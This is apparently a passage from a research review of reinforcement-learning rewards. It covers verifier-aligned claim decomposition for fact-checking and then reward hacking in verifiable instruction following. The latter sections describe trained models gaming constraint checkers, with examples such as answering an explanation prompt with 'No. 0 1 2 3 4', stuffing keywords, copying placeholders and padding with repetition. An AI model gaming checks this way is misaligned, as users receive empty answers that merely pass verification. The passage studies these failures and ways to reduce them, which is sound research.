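The three rewards have equal weights but unequal influence on this choice. Leaving the true sentence whole gains 0.07 on the verifier reward and loses 0.95 on the checklist. Even a perfect verifier reward would bring the single claim's total reward only to 2.00. Training uses Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages preserve the difference between 0.07 and 0.95. If the judge applies the gate strictly, the gate largely determines how finely the model splits sentences.

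The trained system still left some claims unsplit. One true test sentence describes a musician nicknamed Scientist, who worked alongside four other pioneers of his genre. DAD kept all four names in one subclaim, and the verifier approved the sentence. VeriScore wrote a separate subclaim for each name, and the verifier rejected the sentence. The coarser split led to the correct verdict, as in the hotel example.

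The opposite happened with the claim that Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons and received three high honours there. DAD did not split it, and the verifier approved it on evidence that he was a fellow of the college and had received the honours. The label was "not supported". Magomere and colleagues say that DAD could have split the claim, though they also consider the label debatable.

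### Results against other systems

The main experiment has six test sets. Four contain single sentences or longer passages, each with its own label, from the same kind of biographies as the training data, with evidence from Wikipedia. The other two, FELM and BingChat, contain full responses on wider subjects, with evidence from Google Search. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of supported items recognised and the percentage of unsupported items recognised. Guessing would score 50.

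| Test set | Items | Same 8B model, prompt only | VeriScore prompt, 8B | 405B model, prompt only | DAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI, sentences | 300 | 73.2 | 78.6 | 76.8 | 79.7 |
| PerplexityAI, passages | 149 | 69.7 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 73.3 |
| ChatGPT, sentences | 249 | 79.7 | 82.3 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| ChatGPT, passages | 115 | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.7 | 81.6 |
| FELM | 184 | 56.3 | 59.6 | 55.1 | 56.4 |
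| BingChat | 396 | 56.3 | 52.2 | 55.1 | 55.5 |
| Average | | 68.5 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 71.4 |

DAD has the best average, although its model has 8 billion parameters and its teacher has 405 billion. It did better than the same model with only a prompt on every set of biographies, but no better on the full responses, where no system in the table reached 60%. DAD wrote 8.1 subclaims per input on average, about as many as VeriScore, while FActScore wrote 22.9 and had a balanced accuracy of 64.3%.

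Some entries in the table are less reliable. The VeriScore results on FELM and BingChat come from an earlier study with a similar set-up rather than from new runs. The table also gives each of the three prompted models the same balanced accuracy on FELM as on BingChat, which looks like a copying error.

The headline result uses another measure, F1, which combines recall (the share of items recognised) with precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right). Magomere and colleagues report an average macro-F1 of 71.75 for DAD, 69.17 for the prompt alone and 71.07 for the 405-billion-parameter model. Macro-F1 should be the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported items, but the published figures for FELM and BingChat appear to be the F1 for supported items alone.

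The clearest inconsistency in the published scores is the BingChat result for DyDecomp, an earlier decomposer trained with reinforcement learning. Its reported macro-F1 is 67.60, ahead of DAD's 59.21. But DyDecomp recognised only 8% of the unsupported responses, so its F1 on those can't exceed 15, and its macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported responses, can't exceed 58. Recomputing macro-F1 from the published recalls puts DAD ahead, with about 55.5 to DyDecomp's 40.8.

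FELM has the same problem, because a balanced accuracy of 56% is too low for a macro-F1 of 67. On the measure actually reported, a fact-checker that approved every response would score about 69 on BingChat and probably about 70 on FELM, higher than any system tested, so balanced accuracy is the better guide on these two sets.

### What DyDecomp learned from the verifier alone

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) introduced DyDecomp in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*. They noticed that verifiers differ in how much information they handle best at once, which they measure with atomicity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a claim. A claim with one fact has atomicity 0, and a claim with four has atomicity 2. With retrieved evidence, one verifier based on Llama 3 was most confident on single facts, while a fine-tuned T5 model was most confident on claims with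 four, so no fixed rule for how finely to split claims would suit both.

Their policy has only two actions: split the current claim in two or leave it alone. A separate language model, which training doesn't change, does the splitting. The reward is the change in the verifier's confidence:

$$\text{Conf}(c) = |P(\text{true} \mid c) - P(\text{false} \mid c)|, \qquad r = \text{mean Conf(parts)} - \text{Conf(whole)}$$

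This reward needs no labels, which is useful because nobody has labelled the new subclaims. Across the datasets and verifiers that Lu and colleagues tested, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.88. But a verifier can be confident and wrong. If it gives a false claim a 0.95 probability of being true, its confidence is 0.90, while DAD's verifier reward, which uses the label, would be 0.10.

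Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their policy sometimes raised confidence without improving accuracy. On ChatGPT claims that contained four facts each and were checked with retrieved evidence, DyDecomp had the highest confidence of the five methods but the lowest accuracy, at 65.2% compared with 80.9% to 88.7% for the others. On PerplexityAI claims of the same size, it had the highest accuracy, at 66.4% compared with 60.1% for the next best. They attribute the difference to the verifier being too weak for the more complex ChatGPT text.

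In the tests by Magomere and colleagues, DyDecomp produced an average of 1.66 subclaims per input. It barely split even the BingChat responses, which DAD divided into about 31 subclaims each. DyDecomp recognised 94% of the supported BingChat responses but only 8% of the unsupported ones, while DAD recognised 61% of the supported responses and 50% of the unsupported ones. An unsupported response often contains many true statements, and a search based on the whole response may never find the evidence against the false one.

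This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. To stay faithful to DyDecomp's original design, Magomere and colleagues ran it with a different decomposer and verifier from DAD's, and gave it whole responses instead of single sentences. DyDecomp had also trained on claims with 2 to 16 facts, so it may not have learned to handle a response with 30. Removing parts of DAD's own training gives better evidence about a verifier-only reward.

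### Training with some of the rewards removed

The ablation study compares seven versions of the 8-billion-parameter model on two test sets, the PerplexityAI sentences and FELM. All the versions trained with reinforcement learning include the format reward. The FELM column again seems to show F1 for supported responses only.

| Training | PerplexityAI F1 | Subclaims | FELM F1 | Subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
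| None, prompt only | 67.46 | 2.00 | 68.57 | 5.05 |
| Sparse verifier reward, no warm start | 70.86 | 1.95 | 58.94 | 3.78 |
| Dense verifier reward, no warm start | 72.71 | 1.49 | 64.94 | 3.40 |
| Warm start only | 71.55 | 2.28 | 66.39 | 5.01 |
| Warm start, dense verifier reward | 71.70 | 2.03 | 66.10 | 4.43 |
| Warm start, checklist reward | 69.90 | 2.28 | 67.50 | 4.97 |
| Warm start, both rewards | 73.15 | 2.36 | 67.23 | 5.22 |

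Training on the verifier reward made the system split claims more coarsely. Without a warm start, the dense reward cut the number of subclaims by a quarter on PerplexityAI and by a third on FELM. F1 rose by 5.3 points on PerplexityAI, which resembles the training data, and fell by 3.6 on FELM. After a warm start, the verifier reward reduced the number of subclaims by less, and adding the checklist reward raised it to slightly above the number produced by the warm start alone.

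Magomere and colleagues conclude that the policy learns habits from the verifier reward that suit the training data but don't carry over to other data. That fits the large drops on FELM without a warm start. But coarse splitting can't be the only reason for lower scores on FELM, since the warm start alone lowered F1 there by 2.2 points and barely changed the number of subclaims. It's also unclear from a lower subclaim count whether the policy merges facts or leaves them out.

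The dense reward did better than the sparse one on both sets. Magomere and colleagues also point to its higher and smoother reward during training, but this is weak evidence compared with the F1 scores. The dense reward gives 0.75 for a combined probability of 0.5 whatever the label, while the sparse reward is always 0 or 1.

The differences between the three versions that combine a warm start with reinforcement learning are small for test sets of this size. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the standard formula for the sampling error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ items:

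$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

These standard errors are rough because they treat F1 as if it were an accuracy. A score of 73 on the 300 PerplexityAI items has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and a score of 67 on the 184 FELM items has a standard error of about 3.5. If the errors of two versions were independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 3.6 points on PerplexityAI and 4.9 on FELM.

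The versions answered the same items, though, so comparing them item by item would be more precise. If one version were right and the other wrong on 15% of the items, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points on PerplexityAI and 2.9 on FELM. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences with standard errors, but the ablation table has neither.

| Comparison with the full system | PerplexityAI | FELM |
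|---|---|---|
| Full system minus verifier reward only, after warm start | +1.45 | +1.13 |
| Full system minus checklist reward only, after warm start | +3.25 | −0.27 |
| Full system minus prompt only | +5.69 | −1.34 |

Even with the smaller paired standard errors, only the gain of 5.69 points over the prompt is more than twice its standard error. The untrained prompt's lead on FELM could easily be chance, and the two are nearly equal in balanced accuracy, at 56.3% and 56.4%. So the ablation gives no good reason to think training made the system worse on FELM, but it doesn't show an improvement there either. The standard errors also leave out variation between repeated training runs.

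The same caution applies to the main table. If the errors on the six sets were independent, the average would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the difference between two systems would have one of about 1.8. DAD leads the prompted 405-billion-parameter model by only 0.9 points, so saying that the small trained model matched the large one is safer than saying it did better.

### Does the training carry over to another verifier?

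If DAD had only learned to exploit quirks of MiniCheck, its advantage should shrink with a different verifier. Magomere and colleagues tested this by using ClearCheck-8B, which was not used in training, to compare DAD with the untrained model using the same prompt.

| Test set | DAD, balanced accuracy | Prompt only, balanced accuracy | DAD, F1 | Prompt only, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI, sentences | 72.50 | 69.50 | 67.00 | 66.50 |
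| PerplexityAI, passages | 71.70 | 59.70 | 70.80 | 59.80 |
| ChatGPT, sentences | 79.60 | 66.60 | 79.90 | 65.40 |
| ChatGPT, passages | 65.90 | 69.70 | 63.30 | 57.50 |
| FELM | 56.95 | 53.84 | 62.50 | 61.75 |
| BingChat | 51.54 | 53.17 | 18.70 | 24.90 |

DAD did better than the prompt on nine of the twelve measures and worse on three, so the claim that it "consistently outperforms" the prompt is too strong. But its average lead in balanced accuracy was 4.3 points with ClearCheck and 2.9 points with MiniCheck, which is good evidence that what DAD learned about splitting is useful beyond the verifier it trained with.

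DAD did better with MiniCheck than with ClearCheck, but so did the untrained prompt. When the verifier changed from MiniCheck to ClearCheck, average balanced accuracy fell by 5.0 points for DAD and 6.4 points for the prompt. Magomere and colleagues take DAD's result as a sign that aligning a decomposer with a specific verifier gives the best results. The comparison doesn't show this, because MiniCheck may be the better verifier for these tests. Measuring the benefit of alignment would require training a second decomposer with ClearCheck and testing each decomposer with both verifiers.

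### What people thought of the claims

Three of the co-authors rated subclaims by hand to get a measure of quality that played no part in training. Four systems split the same 25 responses into subclaims: DAD, FActScore, VeriScore and the prompted 405-billion-parameter model. The raters didn't know which system had produced which subclaims. They marked each subclaim as verifiable or not, faithful to the source or not, and clear or not. For each sentence, they also marked whether the subclaims covered every verifiable fact and whether they avoided repetition.

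DAD did well on all five criteria and beat the 405-billion-parameter model on most of them. FActScore matched it on completeness but scored close to zero on avoiding repetition. All three raters gave the same mark in 74% to 93% of cases. The results are encouraging for a model of this size, but the sample is small, and researchers rating their own system may recognise its style even when its outputs are unlabelled.

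The ratings compare DAD only with other systems, not with the versions from the ablation study, so they can't show how either reward affected quality. The high scores could come mainly from imitating the teacher. Training on the checklist alone might also have produced even better subclaims, in which case combining the rewards lowered quality.

### The missing checklist item

Magomere and colleagues list coverage as one property of a good set of subclaims, meaning that the set includes every verifiable fact in the sentence. The checklist doesn't measure coverage. The judge assesses each subclaim separately, with instructions not to compare it with the others, so a missing fact doesn't lower the score.

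The verifier reward can even rise when facts are left out. In the true sentence about the hotel, dropping the ownership claim leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and raises the verifier reward from 0.92 to 0.98. If the checklist reward stays at 0.95, the total rises from 2.87 to 2.93. In the false sentence, dropping the true claim about the number of rooms leaves 0.9 and 0.1 and raises the verifier reward from 0.81 to 0.91. The verifier reward falls only when the false claim is left out, dropping to 0.19 with just the two true facts, each at 0.9.

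So the combined reward is better at preserving the facts that determine the verdict than at preserving the rest. The loss may not matter much for a fact-checker that only has to approve or reject a sentence, but it matters more if people read the subclaims to see what the system checked.

There is no sign that DAD omitted facts on a large scale. The full system wrote slightly more subclaims than the version with only a warm start, and raters found it about as complete as the other systems. But subclaim counts are a crude measure, and the raters agreed less about completeness (chance-corrected agreement of 0.5) than about repetition (0.9).

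A later system, *DecomposeRL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026), does reward coverage. It trains a 7-billion-parameter model to check a claim by asking and answering a series of questions about it. For the coverage reward, a judge has to reach the correct verdict from only the claim and the answers, without the source document. Six other rewards cover the format, the verdict, and the questions' number, diversity, necessity and quality. GRPO trains the model on the sum of all seven.

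Roy Dipta and colleagues removed five of these rewards one at a time. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over nine datasets similar to the training data and two that are not.

| Reward removed | Similar data | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 69.8 |
| Necessity | 86.2 | 65.0 |
| Coverage | 86.2 | 65.9 |
| Diversity | 85.7 | 66.6 |
| Quality of questions and answers | 85.6 | 67.8 |
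| Number of questions | 86.2 | 68.1 |

Removing the coverage reward lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on data similar to the training data, but by 3.9 points on other data. If the same holds for DAD, a coverage item might help on responses unlike its training data, where DAD is weakest. The evidence is indirect, because this coverage reward measures whether the answers lead to the right verdict, not whether they include every fact. Removing any of the five rewards lowered accuracy on both kinds of data, so in this system too, rewards for well-made questions made the verdicts more accurate or at least did no harm.

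### Do the experiments support "need not be traded off"?

The ablation comes close to a proper test because it includes two specialists that share DAD's warm start, one trained on the verifier reward and the other on the checklist reward. On verification, DAD scored slightly higher than the verifier specialist on both test sets, but the differences were within sampling error.

There is no comparison of subclaim quality between DAD and the checklist specialist, so the specialist's subclaims could be better, worse or the same. Both F1 columns measure how well the verdicts match the labels, and the table has no human or judge scores for subclaim quality.

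Magomere and colleagues also tried only one weighting, the equal sum, so they didn't measure how the balance between the two goals changes with the weights. At equal weights, the gate may give the checklist so much influence over how finely DAD splits that the verifier reward can do little damage. The goals could conflict at other weights or with a looser gate.

A conflict is also less likely because the checklist defines good subclaims as verifiable, explicit and useful for finding evidence, all of which help a fact-checker. The subclaims are an intermediate product that a program reads, and nobody judges whether they are pleasant or persuasive. The agreement between the rewards here is weak evidence that they would agree for an essay or a medical explanation, where readers may want things that make checking harder.

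Magomere and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They trained with a single verifier and had few suitable datasets. The warm start relied on one teacher, and the judge may have introduced biases. They describe their human evaluation as limited and say that the automatic rewards may miss subtler aspects of quality. The tests covered mainly English text with evidence from Wikipedia and Google, and left out claims that require combining several facts. Splitting the text into sentences first can also lose relations between sentences.

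Within those limits, the study shows that one policy can learn from both rewards at once and produce subclaims that work well with two verifiers and that raters consider good. It also gives some evidence that the checklist counteracts the coarse splitting that the verifier reward encourages. It doesn't show whether adding the verifier reward lowers the quality of the subclaims. Independent raters could test this without any new training by blindly comparing subclaims from the full system with those from the checklist specialist. If they rated the specialist's subclaims higher, the verifier reward would have lowered quality, though further training runs would be needed to find out whether a different weighting or method could avoid this.

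## What happens to answers when a program's approval is the reward?

The DAD study left open whether a verifier reward lowers quality, but researchers have measured this directly for instruction following. For example, a user might ask for an explanation of the tides that includes exactly five numbers. A program can check the count but not whether the response explains the tides. When developers reward only this kind of check, models get better at meeting constraints and worse at answering.

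### Training on constraints alone

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) gave the first clear account of the problem in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, although a later paper credits the Tülu 3 project (2024) with noticing it earlier. They were initially concerned with a different problem: many models had learned to meet the 25 kinds of constraint in IFEval without getting better at others. So they built IFBench, a set of 300 prompts that adds 58 new kinds of constraint to real chatbot requests. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires brackets nested at least five levels deep.

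Each training prompt combined an instruction from a public dataset with added constraints, which were either the kinds used in IFEval or 29 new kinds that don't appear in IFBench. A program checked each constraint, and GRPO trained the policy using the weighted sum of the results as the reward. The reward did not depend on whether the response answered the request.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model already trained with DPO. Of the three tests, AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares answers to general requests, comes closest to measuring answer quality.

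| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier reward and preference reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

With the verifier reward alone, the IFBench score rose by three quarters, but the AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third. Pyatkin and colleagues call this drop slight harm, which understates it. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so the model seems to have kept most of what it knew but become worse at writing answers.

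GPT-4.1 also rated how well each response answered the request with the constraint removed, and it gave the untrained model higher ratings on both benchmarks. In one extreme case, a prompt asked what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit and required certain keywords, at least 972 words and some highlighting. The trained model filled its response with repeated keywords in bold and never mentioned the price of flowers.

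Developers can protect the answers by training in stages, as STAIF does, or by averaging in a judge's marks, as Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback does. Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference reward model, which scores responses by how much people would probably like them. If $V$ is the verifier reward and $S$ the preference score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

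The run with a threshold of 7, which is about the average preference score, recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval but kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on IFBench. Part of the difference may come from shorter training, since this run stopped after 1,100 steps and typical runs took about 2,000.

### Checking intent and setting traps

In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) object that mixing in a preference score trades one ability for another without removing the cause of the hacking. They instead propose IntentCheck, in which a judge works out what the user wanted and decides whether the response delivers it. The response earns a reward of 1 if it passes both this check and the verification of its constraints, and 0 otherwise.

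To detect hacking, they wrote trap instructions that make a shortcut tempting. One asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets. A program that checks only for the brackets would accept the placeholder "title" inside them, so a response that copies it counts as a hack. Other traps catch dummy list entries, empty repetition and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of traps on which the response contains at least one of these patterns. The traps are not used in training, so the policy gets no reward for avoiding them.

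Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck reduced the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The 14.53% may be the rate before training, because the hack rate peaked at 65.74% in a run with only program checks. A smaller judge with 7 billion parameters also reduced hacking substantially. A penalty for drifting from the reference model did not prevent hacking.

The constraint score was also lower with IntentCheck than without it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 72.6% on IFEval before training, 83.7% after training with IntentCheck, and 90.0% after training without it, but the hack rate without it was high. Guo and colleagues describe their method as breaking through the Pareto frontier, yet its lower hack rate came with an IFEval score about six points lower.

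General ability barely changed across 12 benchmarks, scoring 67.0 before training and 67.2 after. On FollowBench, the share of prompts on which the 7-billion-parameter model met every requirement rose from 60.7% to 73.3% for format but fell from 57.6% to 48.8% for content. The 32-billion-parameter model improved slightly on content, so the loss may be specific to the smaller model.

### The same pattern in released models

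By 2026, developers were using IFBench to compare leading models, and the ranking site Artificial Analysis judged instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested whether responses with high constraint scores can still be poor answers. They used IFBench's programs to score constraint satisfaction from 0 to 100. To measure response quality, they had three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate how well each response answered the request, from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings.

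Frontier models that met more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. All the models that Yoon and colleagues tested without constraints scored highly, so weaker answering ability doesn't explain the difference. Adding a constraint lowered quality for every one of these models, and the drop was largest for those that met the most constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for quality when asked only to explain a topic. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality.

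Differences between companies' models can have many causes, so Yoon and colleagues also compared checkpoints of the same model from before and after reinforcement learning. They used three pairs published by the developers of OLMo 3, a family of openly released models. In each pair, the later checkpoint met more constraints but gave worse answers.

This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint reward, because the reinforcement learning described in *Olmo 3* (2025) also used rewards for mathematics, code and general quality. In the paper's training curves for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the two general-quality scores rose along with the instruction-following reward. If that model is among the three pairs, its quality rose on the prompts where training rewarded quality but fell on IFBench's constrained prompts.

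### What the verifier reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain the problem. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraint and $y$ a response. The probability that a good model would give this response to the whole prompt is proportional to a product of two factors:

$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x) \cdot p(c \mid x, y)$$

The constant of proportionality is the same for every response, so the best response maximises

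$$\log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term depends on whether the response meets the constraint, which the program can check. The second depends on how likely the response would be if the user had sent only the request. The response "No. 0 1 2 3 4," scores perfectly on the first term but very poorly on the second, because hardly anyone would offer it as an explanation. The verifier reward covers only the first term. In the OLMo 3 checkpoints, the likelihood of responses under the request alone fell along with their quality.

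Bayes' rule doesn't show that likely answers are good. A model may assign a high probability to a dull or mistaken answer, so likelihood is another proxy reward, and it can be hacked too.

### Why rewarding likelihood directly failed

The obvious fix is to add the missing term to the reward. Yoon and colleagues measured it with the average log-likelihood per token, using the model from before reinforcement learning and showing it only the request:

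$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. One experiment added a bonus of $0.1\,e^{\ell}$ for responses with a positive verifier reward. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to repeat itself. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than with no bonus.

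Repetition raises the bonus because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Suppose a 50-token answer has an average log-likelihood of −1.5 per token, and the model then repeats its last phrase for 450 tokens at −0.1 each. The average rises to −0.24 and the bonus from 0.02 to 0.08, although the reader learns nothing more. Bayes' rule uses the total log-likelihood, which every extra token lowers. Taking the average removes that penalty, but keeping the total would have favoured very short responses.

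### CALIF's three regions

Yoon and colleagues' method, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), rewards a response for being about as likely as a normal answer, with no extra credit for being more likely than that. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The method then computes how likely each response is under the request alone. The constrained response gives the lower bound $\ell_0$, and the unconstrained one gives the upper bound $\ell_1$. If $V$ is the share of constraints met, the reward during training is

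$$R = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ V + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } V > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Below the lower bound, the response may answer the request less well than the original model did, so it gets no bonus. Above the upper bound, the response is more predictable than a natural answer, which suggests repetition, so it gets zero reward. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, the response keeps its verifier reward up to $\ell_1$ and gets zero reward above it. CALIF needs only one extra pass through the original model to compute the likelihood, and no judge.

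The next table compares the rewards for one constraint worth 1 point, assuming that each quality check works as intended.

| Response | Verifier only | With preference model | With IntentCheck | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and meets the constraint | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Meets the constraint with a few empty words | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Meets the constraint with endless repetition | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
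| Answers well but breaks the constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under CALIF, a short non-answer that passes still earns far more than a good answer that fails. GRPO can enlarge the effect of the 0.1 bonus because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all four responses to a prompt pass and two of them earn the bonus, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if two had passed and two had failed. This may be why even a bonus of 0.001 preserved quality in Yoon and colleagues' tests. But if only two of the four pass, one with an answer and one without, their advantages are 1.09 and 0.90, so training reinforces the non-answer almost as strongly as the answer.

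Removing either bound made the answers worse. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
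| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, even an empty response earned the bonus, and quality was no better than with the verifier reward alone. Without the upper bound, responses grew longer and more predictable.

Yoon and colleagues also tried to protect quality with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. At the highest setting, quality returned to 3.98, but constraint satisfaction was only 23.00, compared with 28.78 for CALIF at about the same quality. CALIF therefore achieved a better combination of the two than any setting of this penalty, so part of the quality loss under the verifier reward came from a conflict in training.

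### Are the missing ten points a true trade-off?

The main experiment covered five set-ups: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and Tülu 3 8B. All of them trained on the same 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. GPT-5.6 Sol alone rated quality. The averages are:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
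| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

The verifier reward alone raised constraint satisfaction by 17.95 points and lowered quality by 1.55. CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.66 points and barely changed quality, which rose by 0.08. On IFBench's 300 prompts, these averages correspond to about 81 passes before training, 135 with the verifier reward and 104 with CALIF.

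CALIF beats the untrained models on both average constraint satisfaction and average quality. The verifier-only policy scores 10.29 points higher than CALIF on constraint satisfaction but 1.63 points lower on quality, so neither trained policy is better on both. In a weighted sum, the verifier-only policy would score higher if a point of quality were worth less than about 6.3 points of constraint satisfaction. However, satisfying the constraints is of little use to the user if the response doesn't answer the request.

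Some of the extra passes are clearly of that kind. One prompt asked for definitions of four types of music in a list with unusual markers. The verifier-only policy listed the four names without defining them, which passed but scored 1 for quality. CALIF's policy defined all four with the right markers and scored 6. Another prompt asked what a piece of code does and limited how often any word could appear. The untrained model had already passed with a good explanation, rated 7. After training on the verifier reward, the model answered only "config". Both prompts allowed a response that passed and scored well, so neither forced a trade-off between the two goals.

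The averages by outcome show the same pattern. On prompts where the model passed both before and after training, the verifier reward lowered quality by 1.26 points, although there was no failed check to fix, while CALIF left quality unchanged. On prompts that went from failing to passing, quality fell by 2.05 points with the verifier reward and by 0.28 with CALIF. This second comparison is less direct because different prompts went from failing to passing under each method, and CALIF's may have been easier.

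Other research shows that models often give worse answers under a constraint than they need to. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found that banning a common word or punctuation mark made seven instruction-tuned models' answers 14% to 48% less comprehensive. They then let three of the models answer freely and rewrite the answer to fit the constraint. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rewritten answers kept 96% of their original length, compared with 49% when it answered under the constraint from the start. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 59% and 13%. This test used only ten prompts and measured length, but it suggests that the models could have given much fuller answers under the constraint.

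Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took constraints from a model's own correct solutions, such as their length or method, and asked the model to solve the same tasks with those constraints stated. The model had therefore already written a correct answer that met the constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved only 91.4% of the tasks again, and many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved between 65% and 82%. The constraints don't account for the whole loss. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 86.5% of the tasks again with constraints and 92.7% when the researchers only made the question longer.

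But some constraints may make even the best possible answer worse. Some IFBench prompts require each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, and others forbid spaces. Pyatkin and colleagues checked the prompts by hand to avoid ones where a model couldn't satisfy both the request and the constraint, but they accept that the best summary of a text probably wouldn't follow the alphabet. The verifier-only policies gained most on constraints about words, and their quality also fell most on those constraints.

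CALIF may also miss passes that would not lower quality. Each bound comes from a single sampled response, so an unlucky sample can leave a good answer unrewarded. Yoon and colleagues used several samples to widen the region for Qwen3-1.7B, and constraint satisfaction rose from 28.78 to 30.67 while quality barely moved, from 4.01 to 4.00. The gain in constraint satisfaction is about six prompts, so it could be chance.

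The ten-point gap therefore probably includes many empty passes, some passes that a better method could achieve with a proper answer, and some where the constraint does limit the answer. The averages can't show how large each group is. Counting the responses that both pass and reach a set quality score would help, as would comparing the two policies on the same prompts. No policy in these experiments matched the verifier-only level of constraint satisfaction while keeping the original quality, so a true trade-off remains possible.

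### How much depends on the judges

All the quality scores in the CALIF experiments come from language models, and they depend on how the responses are presented to the judge. In Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same judge's ratings showed a 3.5% loss of quality when it rated responses one at a time and a 23.4% loss of comprehensiveness when it compared them side by side. A short answer can seem fine on its own because its omissions only show next to a fuller one. Ten human evaluators, who didn't know which response was which, also found substantial losses and ranked the three models they assessed in the same order as the judges. The losses were therefore real, and rating responses one at a time understated them.

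The averages for CALIF come from single ratings, but Yoon and colleagues also ran a side-by-side comparison. CALIF beat the verifier-only policy 78.1% of the time, counting ties as half a win, which supports the large difference between the two. The claim that CALIF preserves the original quality rests on comparisons with the untrained models, where a small loss could go unnoticed.

Some correct responses also get low ratings. Three of IFBench's 58 constraints require the model to copy text, and one of those three requires it to ignore all other requests. A response that follows one of these constraints gets a low rating because it is judged as an answer to the request. There are too few of these constraints to explain most of the fall in quality.

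Using a judge's score as a reward raises the same issue. Yoon and colleagues replaced CALIF's likelihood bonus with a bonus for responses that a 30-billion-parameter judge rated above average. For Tülu 3 8B, quality was higher than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23), but constraint satisfaction was lower (26.89 against 29.78). The quality comparison favours the judge-trained policy because the judge used the same instructions in training and evaluation. Judges can also mark criteria as met when they aren't, and training can exploit these errors.

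Three benchmarks that score responses against detailed criteria offer a broader check, though they also rely largely on language models as judges. CALIF beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the verifier reward alone did so in 14. Three of CALIF's five losses, of 0.1 to 0.9 points, were on ComplexBench's score for useful and factually correct answers, the measure closest to answer quality. CALIF slightly raised that score in the other two set-ups, while the verifier reward alone lowered it in all five, by as much as 10.2 points.

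## Does winning a fact-checker's or a proof-checker's approval cost quality?

Training for a fact-checker's or proof-checker's approval can reduce quality. Rewarding a fact-checker's score alone has made answers less helpful, and training mathematical solutions to be easy to check has made fewer of them correct. Such training should still be safer than rewarding the number count in an answer, which few readers care about, because readers do want true statements and solutions they can follow.

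### Precision, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long factual answers. They used VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each against web search results. An answer's precision is the share of its claims that the evidence supports.

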